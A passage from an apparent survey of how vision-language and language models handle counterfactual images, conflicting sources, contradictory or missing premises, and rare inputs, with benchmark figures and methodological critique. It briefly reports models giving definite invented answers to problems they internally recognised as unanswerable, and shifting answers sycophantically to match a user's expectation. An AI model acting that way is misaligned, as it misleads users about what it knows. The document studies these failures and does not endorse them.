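All three models reported the colour in the image almost as accurately when the colour was odd as when it was normal. But when the question was about strawberries in general, an odd image roughly halved their accuracy. For size, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 23.2%.

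A model that always answered from the image would get nearly full marks on the "this" questions and fail the "most" questions about altered images. CounterCount's questions are only about the object in the picture, so it would not detect this fault. A test of whether a model uses its prior appropriately needs both forms of the question.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the colour test on five models, asking what colour the object "usually" is. Accuracy on the altered images ranged from 17.7% for Qwen-VL with 3 billion parameters to 55.7% for Qwen-VL with 7 billion. Larger models in the same family did better, but size is not the only factor, since LLaVA-NeXT also has 7 billion parameters and scored only 21.7%.

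Ortu and colleagues found a similar effect in sentence completion. Without an image, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% as the next word after "The wolf is howling at the". With an image of a wolf howling at the sun, the probability of "moon" fell to 17% and that of "sun" rose to 26%. The correct response is debatable because the sentence refers to the picture, which makes "sun" a reasonable completion. The result is therefore better evidence of which source the model follows than of an error.

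### How models settle the conflict

A VLM processes its input in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from other parts of the input, such as the pixels of the strawberry or the words of the question. An MLP block then transforms the information at each position. Researchers can estimate the model's most likely answer at any layer by decoding that layer's state as if it came from the last layer.

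Golovanevsky and colleagues did this for the "most" questions about altered images. In LLaVA-NeXT, the probability of the usual colour typically rose in the middle and later layers, but the colour in the image became more probable near the end. The more probable of the two colours switched at least once in 58% of the colour examples for LLaVA-NeXT, 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro. The models had therefore often retrieved the right answer before they gave the wrong one.

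They also steered the models by adding a fixed pattern to their internal states in a few layers. The pattern was the average difference between the states produced by "this" and "most" questions. On average, this steering changed 92.5% of wrong colour answers from the usual colour to the one in the image. Steering in the opposite direction worked in only 46–57% of cases.

To find the components responsible, Lietzow and colleagues swapped the output of individual attention heads between a run with the "usually" question and a run with the question about the object in the picture. They noted which swaps moved the model towards the other answer. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads had a marked effect, mostly in the second half of the network. When they switched off the heads that promoted the change, 68–96% of the answers based on prior knowledge changed, while only 0.8–7.5% of those based on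 the image did. They conclude that these models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to override it.

The default may be weaker than those figures suggest. The heads were chosen because they responded to a difference between two questions, so some may carry the word "usually" instead of the knowledge that strawberries are red, as Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge. When they selected heads by changing the image instead of the question, switching those heads off changed up to 40.6% of the answers based on the image. They also analysed only examples where the model had answered both questions correctly, and tested no model with more than 10 billion parameters.

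Ortu and colleagues found that in two models, attention tended to favour the image, while MLP blocks tended to favour the usual answer. They picked the 20 attention heads that most favoured each side and changed how strongly these heads attended to the image and the text. In LLaVA-NeXT, this raised the share of completions that matched the usual answer from 27% to 74%, or lowered it to 16%. Changing 100 random heads had little effect.

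These studies seem to conflict with CounterCount, where the models often gave the usual answer even though the question was about the picture. This is probably because some evidence is easier to use. The blue of a strawberry covers the whole fruit, but a fifth leg affects the answer only if the model counts the legs. When the evidence is hard to read, the prior has more influence. Similarly, in the study by Barua and colleagues, blurring an image made models rely more on the accompanying text.

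The image also helps activate the prior. The parrot's shape makes the model expect two legs, and the extra legs are a small part of an otherwise normal-looking parrot. "Image against memory" is therefore a slightly misleading description of CounterCount, because the conflict is between the expectation created by the whole image and one detail in it.

Attention measurements fit this account. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the counted parts was 35.2% higher when it answered correctly than when it did not. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%. Strengthening that attention raised accuracy in all 14 open models. However, the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model, which will often produce a small gain by luck, and they call the result an upper bound. The gain for Gemma-4-31B was 0.9 points, or five images out of 554.

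### Altered facts in documents

The corresponding test for text is entity substitution. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used it on question-answering models in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. The tester takes a passage that contains the answer to a question and replaces the answer with another name, date or number. For example, if a passage is changed to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model asked where the tower is can answer "Paris" from memory or "Rome" from the passage.

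The score is the memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the number of questions for which the model gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the number for which it gives the substitute. The ratio is 0 if the model never gives the original answer from memory, and 1 if it never gives the substitute from the passage.

Unlike the prior-following error rate, the ratio leaves out other answers. A model that gives the original answer to 5 questions out of 100, the substitute to 5 and something else to the other 90 has a ratio of 0.5, the same as a model that splits all 100 evenly between the two. The same formula gives 0.44 for the average results on CounterCount and 0.82 for the counting images in PriVE-Bench.

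A low ratio can also mean that the model never knew the original answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the ratio doesn't distinguish this from cases where the model knew the answer but followed the passage. Asking each question first without the passage would show whether the model knew the answer.

Longpre and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on the kind of fact. When the original answer was a person, place or organisation, their model tended to adopt the substitute. When it was a date or number, the model more often kept the original. If the substitute was also of the wrong type, such as a name where a number belonged, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to those in its training data. The rate was low on less familiar questions.

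Training also affected the ratio. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) examined a model trained to answer from several passages at once. It rarely relied on memory, with ratios below 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another. It relied on memory more when the passages were less likely to contain the answer, which is sensible when sources are unreliable.

Whether answering "Paris" is a mistake depends on the purpose of the test. In a reading test, the model should report what the passage claims. But a model that answers the public's questions from retrieved documents should resist false claims in them. Longpre and colleagues note that keeping the original answer may give some protection against misinformation.

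*ClashEval* (2024) counts the true answer as correct and varies how far the document's claim is from the truth. A small error in a date is more believable than a huge one, so a model that checks documents against its own knowledge should accept small errors more often. The table gives results for cases where only the model's own answer was right and cases where only the document was right.

| Model | Followed the wrong document | Followed the right document |
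|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones almost twice as often. A test with only correct documents would have rated them the same, while a test with only false documents would give the best score to a model that ignored every document. The five models' main fault was relying on documents too much. When their own answers were wrong, they kept them in only 4% to 7% of cases.

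All of these text results come from models from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may no longer hold. Most of the newer evidence comes from images, and Lietzow and colleagues describe their blue strawberries as a visual counterpart of entity substitution.

### Image artefacts and counting skill

Models may fail on edited images because of flaws left by the editing rather than because of a prior. Both images in a CounterCount pair are synthetic, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, but only one has been edited. Sun and colleagues concede that they cannot fully exclude an effect of artefacts in PriVE-Bench. They add that generated images may inherit the priors of the models that made them.

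The human scores show that the edited parts are visible, but the 97.5% is the accuracy of a majority vote among 25 people, not of a typical person. If each person were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. The participants had also passed a trial in which six of the ten images had unusual counts, so they knew what to expect. This may be why the written warning made almost no difference to them (97.8% with it, 97.5% without). The fairest comparison is probably with the models that received the warning, and their average was still 44 points lower.

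A human baseline can't rule out flaws that affect models but not people. A more direct control would be to edit an image without changing the count, such as by repainting a leg, and check whether accuracy falls. Visual CounterFact includes a similar test for colour. Recolouring an object lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 4.2 points when the question was about "this" object, so the edit itself did little harm. Adding a limb is a more complicated edit, so the result may not carry over. Ortu and colleagues repeated their experiment on a separate dataset with more realistic images and obtained similar results.

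A harder objection is that the models may be bad at counting. Ordinary images can't test this, because a model could correctly answer that a dog has four legs either by counting them or by remembering the number. On CounterCount's edited images, accuracy fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more, with no such decline on ordinary images. Poor counting is therefore probably part of the problem for the larger numbers.

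Alzahrani and colleagues reply that poor counting would spread the errors over different numbers, whereas 77% of the errors were the usual count. The direction of the errors somewhat supports this. A model that tended to miss parts would often give the usual count when a part had been added, but not when one had been removed, because the usual count is then too high. The models gave the usual count in both cases, and more often after removals.

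But the reply is incomplete, because a model that can't determine the count should also give the usual one. If it can't distinguish four legs from five on a dog, "four" is the best guess, since almost all dogs have four. Prior-following errors therefore show that the prior determined the wrong answer, but not whether the model detected the fifth leg and disregarded it or never detected it.

The blurring experiment is better evidence that the prior causes errors even when the counted parts are visible. Blurring adds no information about the count, yet accuracy rose, which poor counting alone would not explain. The rise probably underestimates the prior's effect, because the shape of a leg or feather can still reveal the animal. The remaining errors could come from a strong prior or from poor counting. Testing the same models on unfamiliar objects with no usual number of parts, drawn with the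 same counts and similar layouts, would help separate these two causes.

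## Inputs that contradict themselves

A reader can detect a contradiction within an input without knowing anything about its subject. If one document gives 1816 as the year a university opened and another gives 1916, at least one of them is wrong. Noticing that a five-legged dog is anomalous, by contrast, requires knowing that dogs have four legs. Self-contradictory inputs test whether a model compares the parts of its input with each other. Researchers have built them from documents, databases, and the premises of logic and maths problems.

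| What disagrees | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Two documents | One names the tiger in the novel Life of Pi as Richard Parker, the other as William Shakespeare | Report that the documents give different names |
| A text and a database | An article places Richard Nixon's death in Los Angeles, a database entry in New York City | Report both places, and choose one only for a stated reason |
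| Two or more premises | "If A then B", "A is true" and "B is false" | Point out that the premises can't all be true |

An input that contradicts itself seldom shows which claim is right. A model may have learned that Nixon died in New York City, but a test that rewards this answer measures the model's knowledge as well as its reading comprehension.

### Conflicts reported, conflicts missed and false alarms

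Accuracy on contradictory inputs is a poor score on its own. If the answer key contains the true answer, a model that never notices the conflict is still marked correct whenever it happens to pick the right side. If the answer key says "conflict", a model can score perfectly by reporting a conflict every time. The tester therefore also needs consistent inputs, where any reported conflict is a false alarm, just as a test of declining needs valid inputs.

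Suppose four models each read 100 contradictory inputs and 100 consistent ones. Precision is the share of a model's conflict reports that are right.

| Model | Conflicts reported | Conflicts missed | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy on all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 80 | 20 | 5 | 94% | 87.5% |
| G | 95 | 5 | 40 | 70% | 77.5% |
| Always reports a conflict | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
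| Never reports a conflict | 0 | 100 | 0 | undefined | 50% |

F has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If only the contradictory inputs were counted, G would score higher than F, and the model that always reports a conflict would score higher than both.

Accuracy on the whole set can also mislead if contradictions are rare. Suppose only 100 of 2,000 inputs contradict themselves. At the same rates, F reports 80 real conflicts and raises 95 false alarms, so more than half of its reports are wrong. Its accuracy is 94.25%, slightly below the 95% scored by the model that never reports a conflict. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the share of inputs that contradict themselves, so a paper should give both.

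Contradictions may be fairly common in practice. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous.

Some recent benchmarks include consistent inputs for this reason. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026) gives models image tasks whose text contradicts the image, for instance by reversing a visible ranking. It also includes valid tasks and measures how often a model raises unfounded concerns about them, which it calls the over-refusal rate. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one passage that contains the key information, where the model should answer, and one that lacks it, where the model should abstain. These pairs concern missing information, but a tester could pair contradictory and consistent passages in the same way.

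### Documents that disagree

To build *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite passages to support false answers, then joined each new passage to its original. One of the resulting inputs gives the tiger in *Life of Pi* two different names. Three crowd workers judged whether each new passage supported the false answer and no other, and the researchers kept the items that a majority approved, which left 1,500 contradictory inputs drawn from ten sets of questions.

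The prompt told the models to answer "conflict" if the passages contained conflicting information or several answers. Microsoft's Phi-3 models did so 5.8% of the time on average, while OpenAI's GPT-4 models averaged 89.35%. The difficulty was in comparing the passages rather than reading them, since most models did at least as well on the new passages as on the originals when they saw each passage separately. Command R, for example, scored 88% on the new passages and 81% on the originals.

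When Ming and colleagues added the instruction to questions with ordinary passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. They describe this as sycophancy, because the models adjust to the user's apparent expectation of a conflict. The drop in accuracy doesn't show how often the models reported a conflict where there was none, because a false alarm on a question that a model would have answered wrongly anyway doesn't lower accuracy, and the instruction may have caused other mistakes.

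All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the test is still in use. *Thomson* (2026) includes the 1,500 items in its evaluation of a model and relates them to legal work, where a search may return contradictory documents.

### Scoring longer answers with ConflictScore

The single word "conflict" is easy to score, but a user usually wants an explanation of the disagreement. To assess longer answers, ConflictScore uses a language model to split each answer into short factual claims. The model then compares each claim with each document separately and labels the document as supporting, contradictory or irrelevant. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Older metrics treat all the documents as a single source, so one supporting document can be enough for a claim to pass.

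The last step calculates two scores. ConflictScore-Count (CS-C) is the share of claims that are conflicted. ConflictScore-Ratio (CS-R) averages the share of opposing documents over all $n$ claims:

$$\text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+| + |D_i^-|}$$

Here $D_i^+$ is the set of documents that support claim $i$, and $D_i^-$ is the set that contradict it. Lower scores are better. Liu and colleagues describe a chatbot that answered "Should we all get vaccinated?" with an unqualified yes. Two of its documents supported this claim and two contradicted it, so the ratio was 0.5. If the answer had mentioned exceptions such as severe allergies, all four documents would have supported at least part of it. ConflictScore counts partial support as support, so the ratio would have been 0.

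An answer can do well on these scores by leaving out disputed claims, without reporting that there is a dispute. An answer that avoided the disputed subject altogether would get a perfect 0 on both. Padding also helps. If four of an answer's six claims are conflicted, adding six undisputed claims lowers CS-C from 0.67 to 0.33. A claim that every relevant document contradicts gets the worst possible ratio in CS-R but does not raise CS-C, because no document supports it.

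To check the labelling, Liu and colleagues collected 2,293 claims and their documents from existing datasets. Some conflicts came from invented facts, some from ambiguous names or dates, and some from real differences of opinion. The published rates imply that Gemini-3.5-Flash found 1,153 of the 1,280 conflicts (90%) and raised false alarms on 23 of the 1,013 consistent items (2.3%).

The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the datasets, so Gemini probably did better than these figures suggest. But 13 of the 23 false alarms came from just 79 consistent items about contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, a false-alarm rate of 16%. One reason may be that pages on contested questions often argue both sides, which makes them hard to label as supporting or contradicting a claim.

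Liu and colleagues tested three language models on 100 items with conflicting evidence from the same group of contested questions. They asked each model for a three-paragraph report on each item's subject, such as infinite scrolling. The basic prompt did not mention conflicts. The balanced prompt asked the model to be cautious, consider all perspectives and acknowledge conflicts. The third prompt gave detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source and avoiding definite claims unless the sources agreed. Each cell of the table gives CS-C, followed by CS-R in brackets.

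| Model | Basic prompt | Balanced prompt | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% (0.146) | 50.4% (0.142) | 50.2% (0.141) |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% (0.152) | 51.0% (0.145) | 51.2% (0.146) |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% (0.171) | 52.0% (0.164) | 55.8% (0.185) |

About half of the claims in the reports were conflicted. Instructions to be balanced improved scores by only 1.8 percentage points at most, and the detailed rules made Qwen3-32B's score worse. The models appear to have mostly sided with the majority of their documents. In GPT-5.4-Mini's reports under the basic prompt, for example, at most about 28% of the relevant documents opposed a conflicted claim on average.

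The scoring may explain part of the lack of improvement. A model that follows the detailed rules might write that one source recommends infinite scrolling while another advises against it. Most readers would consider this balanced, but ConflictScore may split the sentence into two claims, each supported by some documents and contradicted by others, and count both against the model. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility and call the results suggestive. Every test item contained a conflict, so the test can't show whether the instructions would cause needless hedging when sources agree.

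Telling a model which of its claims are conflicted may work better than a general instruction to weigh the evidence. Liu and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with search results as evidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% when it answered again after being shown the conflicts, compared with 86.8% under the general instruction. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.2%, compared with 84.5%. Some of the advantage may come from the second attempt, which the models did not get under the general instruction.

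### Text against a knowledge graph

Many systems combine documents with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City). *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConflictQA, a benchmark in which the documents and the graph contradict each other.

The researchers began with questions that have known answers in a knowledge graph. Three experts checked whether the relevant triples answered each question, and the researchers kept only the triples that all three accepted. They paired these with Wikipedia summaries, which GPT-4o edited where a needed fact was missing. To create a conflict, the researchers had GPT-4o propose a plausible wrong answer. They then either replaced the right answer in the triples with the wrong one or had GPT-4o write an encyclopedia-style text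 supporting it.

In the simpler half of the benchmark, either source is enough to answer the question. The same 802 questions appear three times, once with two correct sources, once with a wrong graph and once with a wrong text. The prompt warned the models that the evidence might conflict. The table shows, for six of the 12 models, how often the answers exactly matched the answer key.

| Model | Both correct | Graph wrong | Text wrong | Sum of the last two |
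|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3% | 32.1% | 51.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 32.7% | 46.6% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4% | 30.3% | 53.4% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.3% | 33.2% | 40.2% | 73.4% |
| o3-mini | 86.9% | 38.0% | 52.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 7.6% | 52.4% | 60.1% |

All six models lost more accuracy when the graph was wrong than when the text was wrong, so they tended to follow the graph. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably identify the trustworthy source. But in this half of the benchmark, each source gives a complete answer, and the input doesn't have to show which one is right.

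The last column shows how poorly the models could tell which source was false. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy when both sources are correct, and suppose that it follows the graph with probability $p$ and the text otherwise, regardless of which is right. It would score $(1-p)A$ when the graph is wrong and $pA$ when the text is wrong, so the two scores add up to $A$ for any $p$. A model that could recognise the false source would have a higher sum. Only o3-mini's sum exceeds its accuracy with two correct sources, by less than four points.

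A sum below $A$ doesn't necessarily mean that the model chose badly, because exact matching gives no credit for reporting both answers. When asked where Nixon died, GPT-4o gave both Los Angeles and New York City and scored zero, although this was the better response to contradictory evidence. Such replies may have been common. Zhao and colleagues also report F1, which gives partial credit when only some of the listed answers are right. With a wrong graph, GPT-4o's F1 was 54.4%, about 22 points above its exact-match score, compared with a gap of only 3 points when the sources agreed. A reply with one right and one wrong answer has an F1 of 67%, so such replies would explain the wider gap if they made up a little over a quarter of the total.

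Changing the order of the evidence had mixed effects. When the graph was wrong, putting the correct evidence first raised exact-match scores by 10.5 points for GPT-4o and 8.7 points for Qwen3-8B. But it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 9.5 points when the text was wrong. GPT-5.1 and o3-mini changed by less than one point in either case. The scores in the table average both orders.

Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally less sensitive to order and did better under most kinds of conflict. The closest comparison is between the thinking and non-thinking versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. The thinking version scored 3 points higher when the graph was wrong but 13 points lower when the text was wrong. In the harder half of the benchmark, where questions require both sources, the gain was 10 points and the loss was again 13. Thinking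 seems to have made the model rely more on the text and less on the graph, without making it better at recognising which source was false.

Asking ordinary models to reason step by step had a similar effect. It raised exact matches for 11 of the 12 models when the graph was wrong, but had mixed results when the text was wrong. In the Nixon example, GPT-4o gave only Los Angeles after reasoning, on the grounds that the text was more detailed. But a false text can easily be detailed, especially if a language model wrote it.

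Zhao and colleagues also tried having the model list every candidate answer with an explanation before choosing one. This raised GPT-4o's exact-match rate from 32.7% to 43.1% when the graph was wrong, but lowered it from 46.6% to 41.9% when the text was wrong. o3-mini gained under 2 points when the graph was wrong and lost almost 14 when the text was wrong. A user would want to see the list of competing answers, but the benchmark scores only the final answer.

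### Premises that cannot all be true

Contradictions in maths problems don't depend on the reliability of a source. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) adds a false premise to a word problem. In one example, Jonathan needs 2 more toys to have five times as many as James, who has 80. The added premise is that Jonathan needs 10 more. He has 398 toys under the original premise and 390 under the added one, so either answer contradicts one of the premises.

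The benchmark also has a less direct method, in which a language model derives a valid conclusion from the premises, negates it and inserts the negation into the problem. This kind of contradiction should be harder to find, because the model being tested has to work out the valid conclusion before it can see that the problem contradicts it.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) uses the same idea with chains of made-up symbols. In a simplified version, the prompt contains five rules, from "If $X_0$ then $X_1$" to "If $X_4$ then $X_5$", and states that $X_0$ is true. It also states that $X_2$ is false, although $X_0$ and the first two rules imply that it is true. The model has to say whether $X_5$ is "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counts as correct. A program generated the prompts, so the researchers didn't need human judges to confirm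 that each one contained a contradiction.

The experiment covered 16 open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Each model had 40 trials for each number of irrelevant rules, 20 with the contradiction before the chain and 20 with it after. The seven models without special training in reasoning gave the expected answer in only one of 840 trials. The nine reasoning models had success rates from 7.5% to 72.5%.

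Most of the same models scored at or near 100% on consistent chains of up to 64 steps, and many still did at 128. All 16 were right at least 95% of the time on a short consistent chain with one irrelevant rule, so their false-alarm rates there were at most 5%. The reasoning models' higher detection rates therefore don't come from answering "Indeterminate" to everything.

It is less certain whether the others failed to notice the contradiction. The prompt offered "Indeterminate" as an answer but didn't tell the models to use it when premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is formally defensible. The correct answer was also "True" in all the consistent problems, so a model with a strong preference for "True" would do well on them without much reasoning. The models without reasoning training could write at most 128 tokens, which left little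 room to work through the premises. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether a model detected the contradiction internally.

The small number of trials also limits the comparisons. The two best models both scored 72.5%, with a 95% interval from 57% to 84%. The researchers ran Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus on two setups. It scored 71% on one, where only seven trials fitted within the memory limit, and 47.5% on the other, with all 40 trials. The position of the contradiction affected some models' scores, but not in a consistent direction. One small DeepSeek model scored 90% when the contradiction came last and 55% when it came first, while a larger one did better with the contradiction first. The study included no leading commercial models, so it doesn't show whether they have the same weakness.

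### Missing premises and the failure to abstain

Removing a premise creates a related problem, since the input then permits several answers rather than contradicting itself. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the maths and science questions in AbstentionBench by deleting everything before the final question. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) removes information less obviously. In one of its examples, a contest awards 5 points for a right answer and deducts 2 for a wrong one, and the altered version leaves out both numbers. It is then impossible to determine how many problems Olivia solved, but a model may fill in the missing numbers and give a definite answer.

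Most of AbstentionBench's false-premise questions contradict facts about the world, not another part of the input, so they give only indirect evidence about how models handle inputs that contradict themselves. But the benchmark's scoring covers the same two kinds of error. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that are appropriate. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because precision was generally high. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on questions with no known answer to nearly zero on medical cases with missing details, and larger Llama models did hardly better than smaller ones.

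A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Errors of this kind can hide differences between models. If the judge were wrong 12% of the time in both directions, the measured recall would be

$$0.12 + 0.76 \times \text{true recall}$$

and a true gap of 20 points between two models would appear as 15. The judge's errors cannot have been this uniform, since measured recall could then never fall below 12%, yet it was close to zero on the medical cases.

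Some models seem to detect that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. In the examples from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), models without reasoning training quickly pointed out the missing premise, while reasoning models wrote at length and then invented an answer.

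In Islam and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, only the reasoning models gave the expected response with any regularity. But the contradiction in their task appears only after two steps of deduction, whereas a missing number can be obvious from a single reading. Reasoning may help a model find a hidden problem even if training for definite answers makes the model less likely to report one.

If models detect more problems than they report, telling them when to abstain should help. On AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly reducing precision. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

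## Rare and anomalous inputs

A photo of an overturned school bus may be difficult for a model because it is rare, even though it contains no contradiction. "Rare" has at least three meanings in robustness testing, and testers produce each kind of rare input differently.

| Meaning of "rare" | Example | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom seen in training | A school bus on its roof | Collect odd photos, or search a 3D simulator |
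| Extreme in intensity | A chart so faded that its colours merge | Apply a corruption at graded strengths, as in ImageNet-C |
| Unusual combination of ordinary features | A cow in a car park | Collect or edit photos that lack the usual background |

The first meaning depends on the model. If one photo in a million shows an overturned bus, ImageNet's 1.2 million training images contain about one such photo, but a collection of 3.6 billion contains about 3,600. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that very large networks trained on collections of that size were "quite robust to unusual poses". Later models may therefore have trained on many examples of inputs that were rare for the models of 2018.

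### Natural photos that models misclassify

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of unedited photos that fooled ResNet-50. The researchers downloaded photos of 200 kinds of object from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users had already labelled them. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on each photo and deleted it if either network recognised the object in any of ten crops or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how many photos could receive the same wrong label and picked clear ones by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photos. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, limiting repeated mistakes left 1,452, and selecting by hand left 80.

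ResNet-50 usually classifies ordinary photos of the kinds of objects in ImageNet-A with at least 90% accuracy. On ImageNet-A itself, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, while the graduate students who built the set scored an estimated 90%.

Many of the mistakes came from unusual combinations of objects and backgrounds. The networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, so the background could produce the wrong label. A scene such as snow without a shovel can be rare in a training set but common elsewhere.

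Methods that help with artificial corruption did little for the natural photos in ImageNet-A. SIN, which trains a network on pictures repainted in the style of artworks, raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 6 points on ImageNet-C but by only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A. Training on about ten times as many labelled images raised accuracy on ImageNet-A to 11.41%, and the best of the newer designs in the paper, DeiT-base, reached 28.2%. These scores are for image classifiers from 2021 or earlier, so they don't show how current VLMs would perform. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests VLMs on similar natural photos and reports that attempts to improve their robustness often involve trade-offs.

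### Searching a simulator for strange poses

A simulator can produce views that are hard to find in photos. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. They placed each object at random positions, distances and angles against a plain background and had the widely used image classifier Inception-v3 name it.

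Inception-v3 recognised 83% of the objects in common views, but it recognised the median object in only 3.09% of the random poses. For a typical object, a rotation of 8 to 10 degrees could cause a mistake. The 3.09% does not measure how well the network would do on a road, where poses such as an upside-down bus are rare. The random poses also included very distant objects, and most of the network's correct answers were for objects close to the camera.

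Nearly all the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled two other classifiers, AlexNet (99.9%) and ResNet-50 (99.4%). This is weaker evidence of shared faults than it looks, because nearly all of Inception-v3's mistakes would overlap with theirs if those networks were also wrong about most random poses. The overlap with YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photos, was 75.5%.

Training on the difficult poses did not help much with new objects of the same kinds. The 2022 paper also concludes that adding altered training images is not an easy fix, because it would take very many pictures of objects in unusual poses.

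Later models do much better, at least on an easier test. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on the rotated-object test by Ollikka and colleagues, although the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time still lost considerable accuracy. Comparing Gemini's score directly with Inception-v3's would greatly exaggerate the progress, because Gemini chose between only two names, so guessing would have scored 50%, while Inception-v3 chose among 1,000. When people saw each picture of a rotated object for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy also fell, close to that of the vision networks.

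### The bias from selecting one model's failures

ImageNet-A contains only photos that ResNet-50 got wrong, so ResNet-50 scores low on it by design, and comparing that score with other models' scores is unfair. Suppose two equally accurate models, F and G, each misclassify 100 of 1,000 photos, including 40 that both get wrong. If a tester keeps only the photos F misclassified, F scores 0% and G scores 60%. If the tester keeps only the photos G misclassified, the scores are reversed.

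The bias also affects models that resemble the one used for selection, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A model with a very different design may look more robust only because the tester threw away the photos it gets wrong.

The score on selected photos also doesn't measure how common failures are. The 80 dragonfly photos in ImageNet-A are about 0.1% of the photos that the researchers downloaded. Such a test set can show that a model fails on some clear photos, but estimating the failure rate requires a random sample.

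Hendrycks and colleagues tested the photos on DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection, and it scored around 2%. The photos' difficulty is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of ResNet-50 alone, but comparisons between models are still biased.

Ollikka and colleagues reduced the bias by leaving EfficientNet, the network they had used to select difficult poses, out of the comparison. But for the poses it had failed on, they offered its wrong answer as the alternative to the correct name. Similar networks may be especially likely to choose that answer, so both the choice of pictures and the answer options can bias the comparison.

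### CHAOS and damaged charts

Graded corruption avoids this selection problem because the tester damages every input in the same way, whether or not a model fails on it. In *CHAOS*, Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied ten kinds of visual damage to charts, including blur, warping, fading and speckles. They also altered the questions about the charts in five ways, four of which were types of misspelling. Each change had easy, middle and hard levels.

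The researchers set the levels of visual damage by testing 42 people. Each participant started with the most severe of ten levels and moved to milder ones until they could read the chart and answer a question about it. The easy level was the most severe one by which at least 90% had succeeded. The middle level was the one at which the most people first succeeded, and the hard level was the most severe one at which anyone succeeded. For warping, these were levels 3, 5 and 9.

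The table shows the accuracy of five of the 13 models under visual damage, averaged over the ten kinds.

| Model | Undamaged | Easy | Middle | Hard | CHAOS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.8% | 85.5% | 75.2% | 49.9% | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 69.9% | 62.4% | 45.5% | 79.5 |
| InternVL2 | 85.1% | 81.0% | 67.8% | 38.7% | 76.2 |
| ChartMoE | 84.5% | 78.5% | 63.4% | 38.9% | 74.9 |
| ChartAssistant | 79.9% | 48.3% | 38.0% | 24.9% | 56.8 |

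The paper states that performance drops by at least 4% even at the easy level, but Qwen2.5-VL lost only 2.3 points. It also reports that models specialised in charts were less robust on average than general ones, though their losses varied widely. Three of the five specialised models lost 28 to 32 points at the easy level, while ChartMoE and TinyChart lost about 6.

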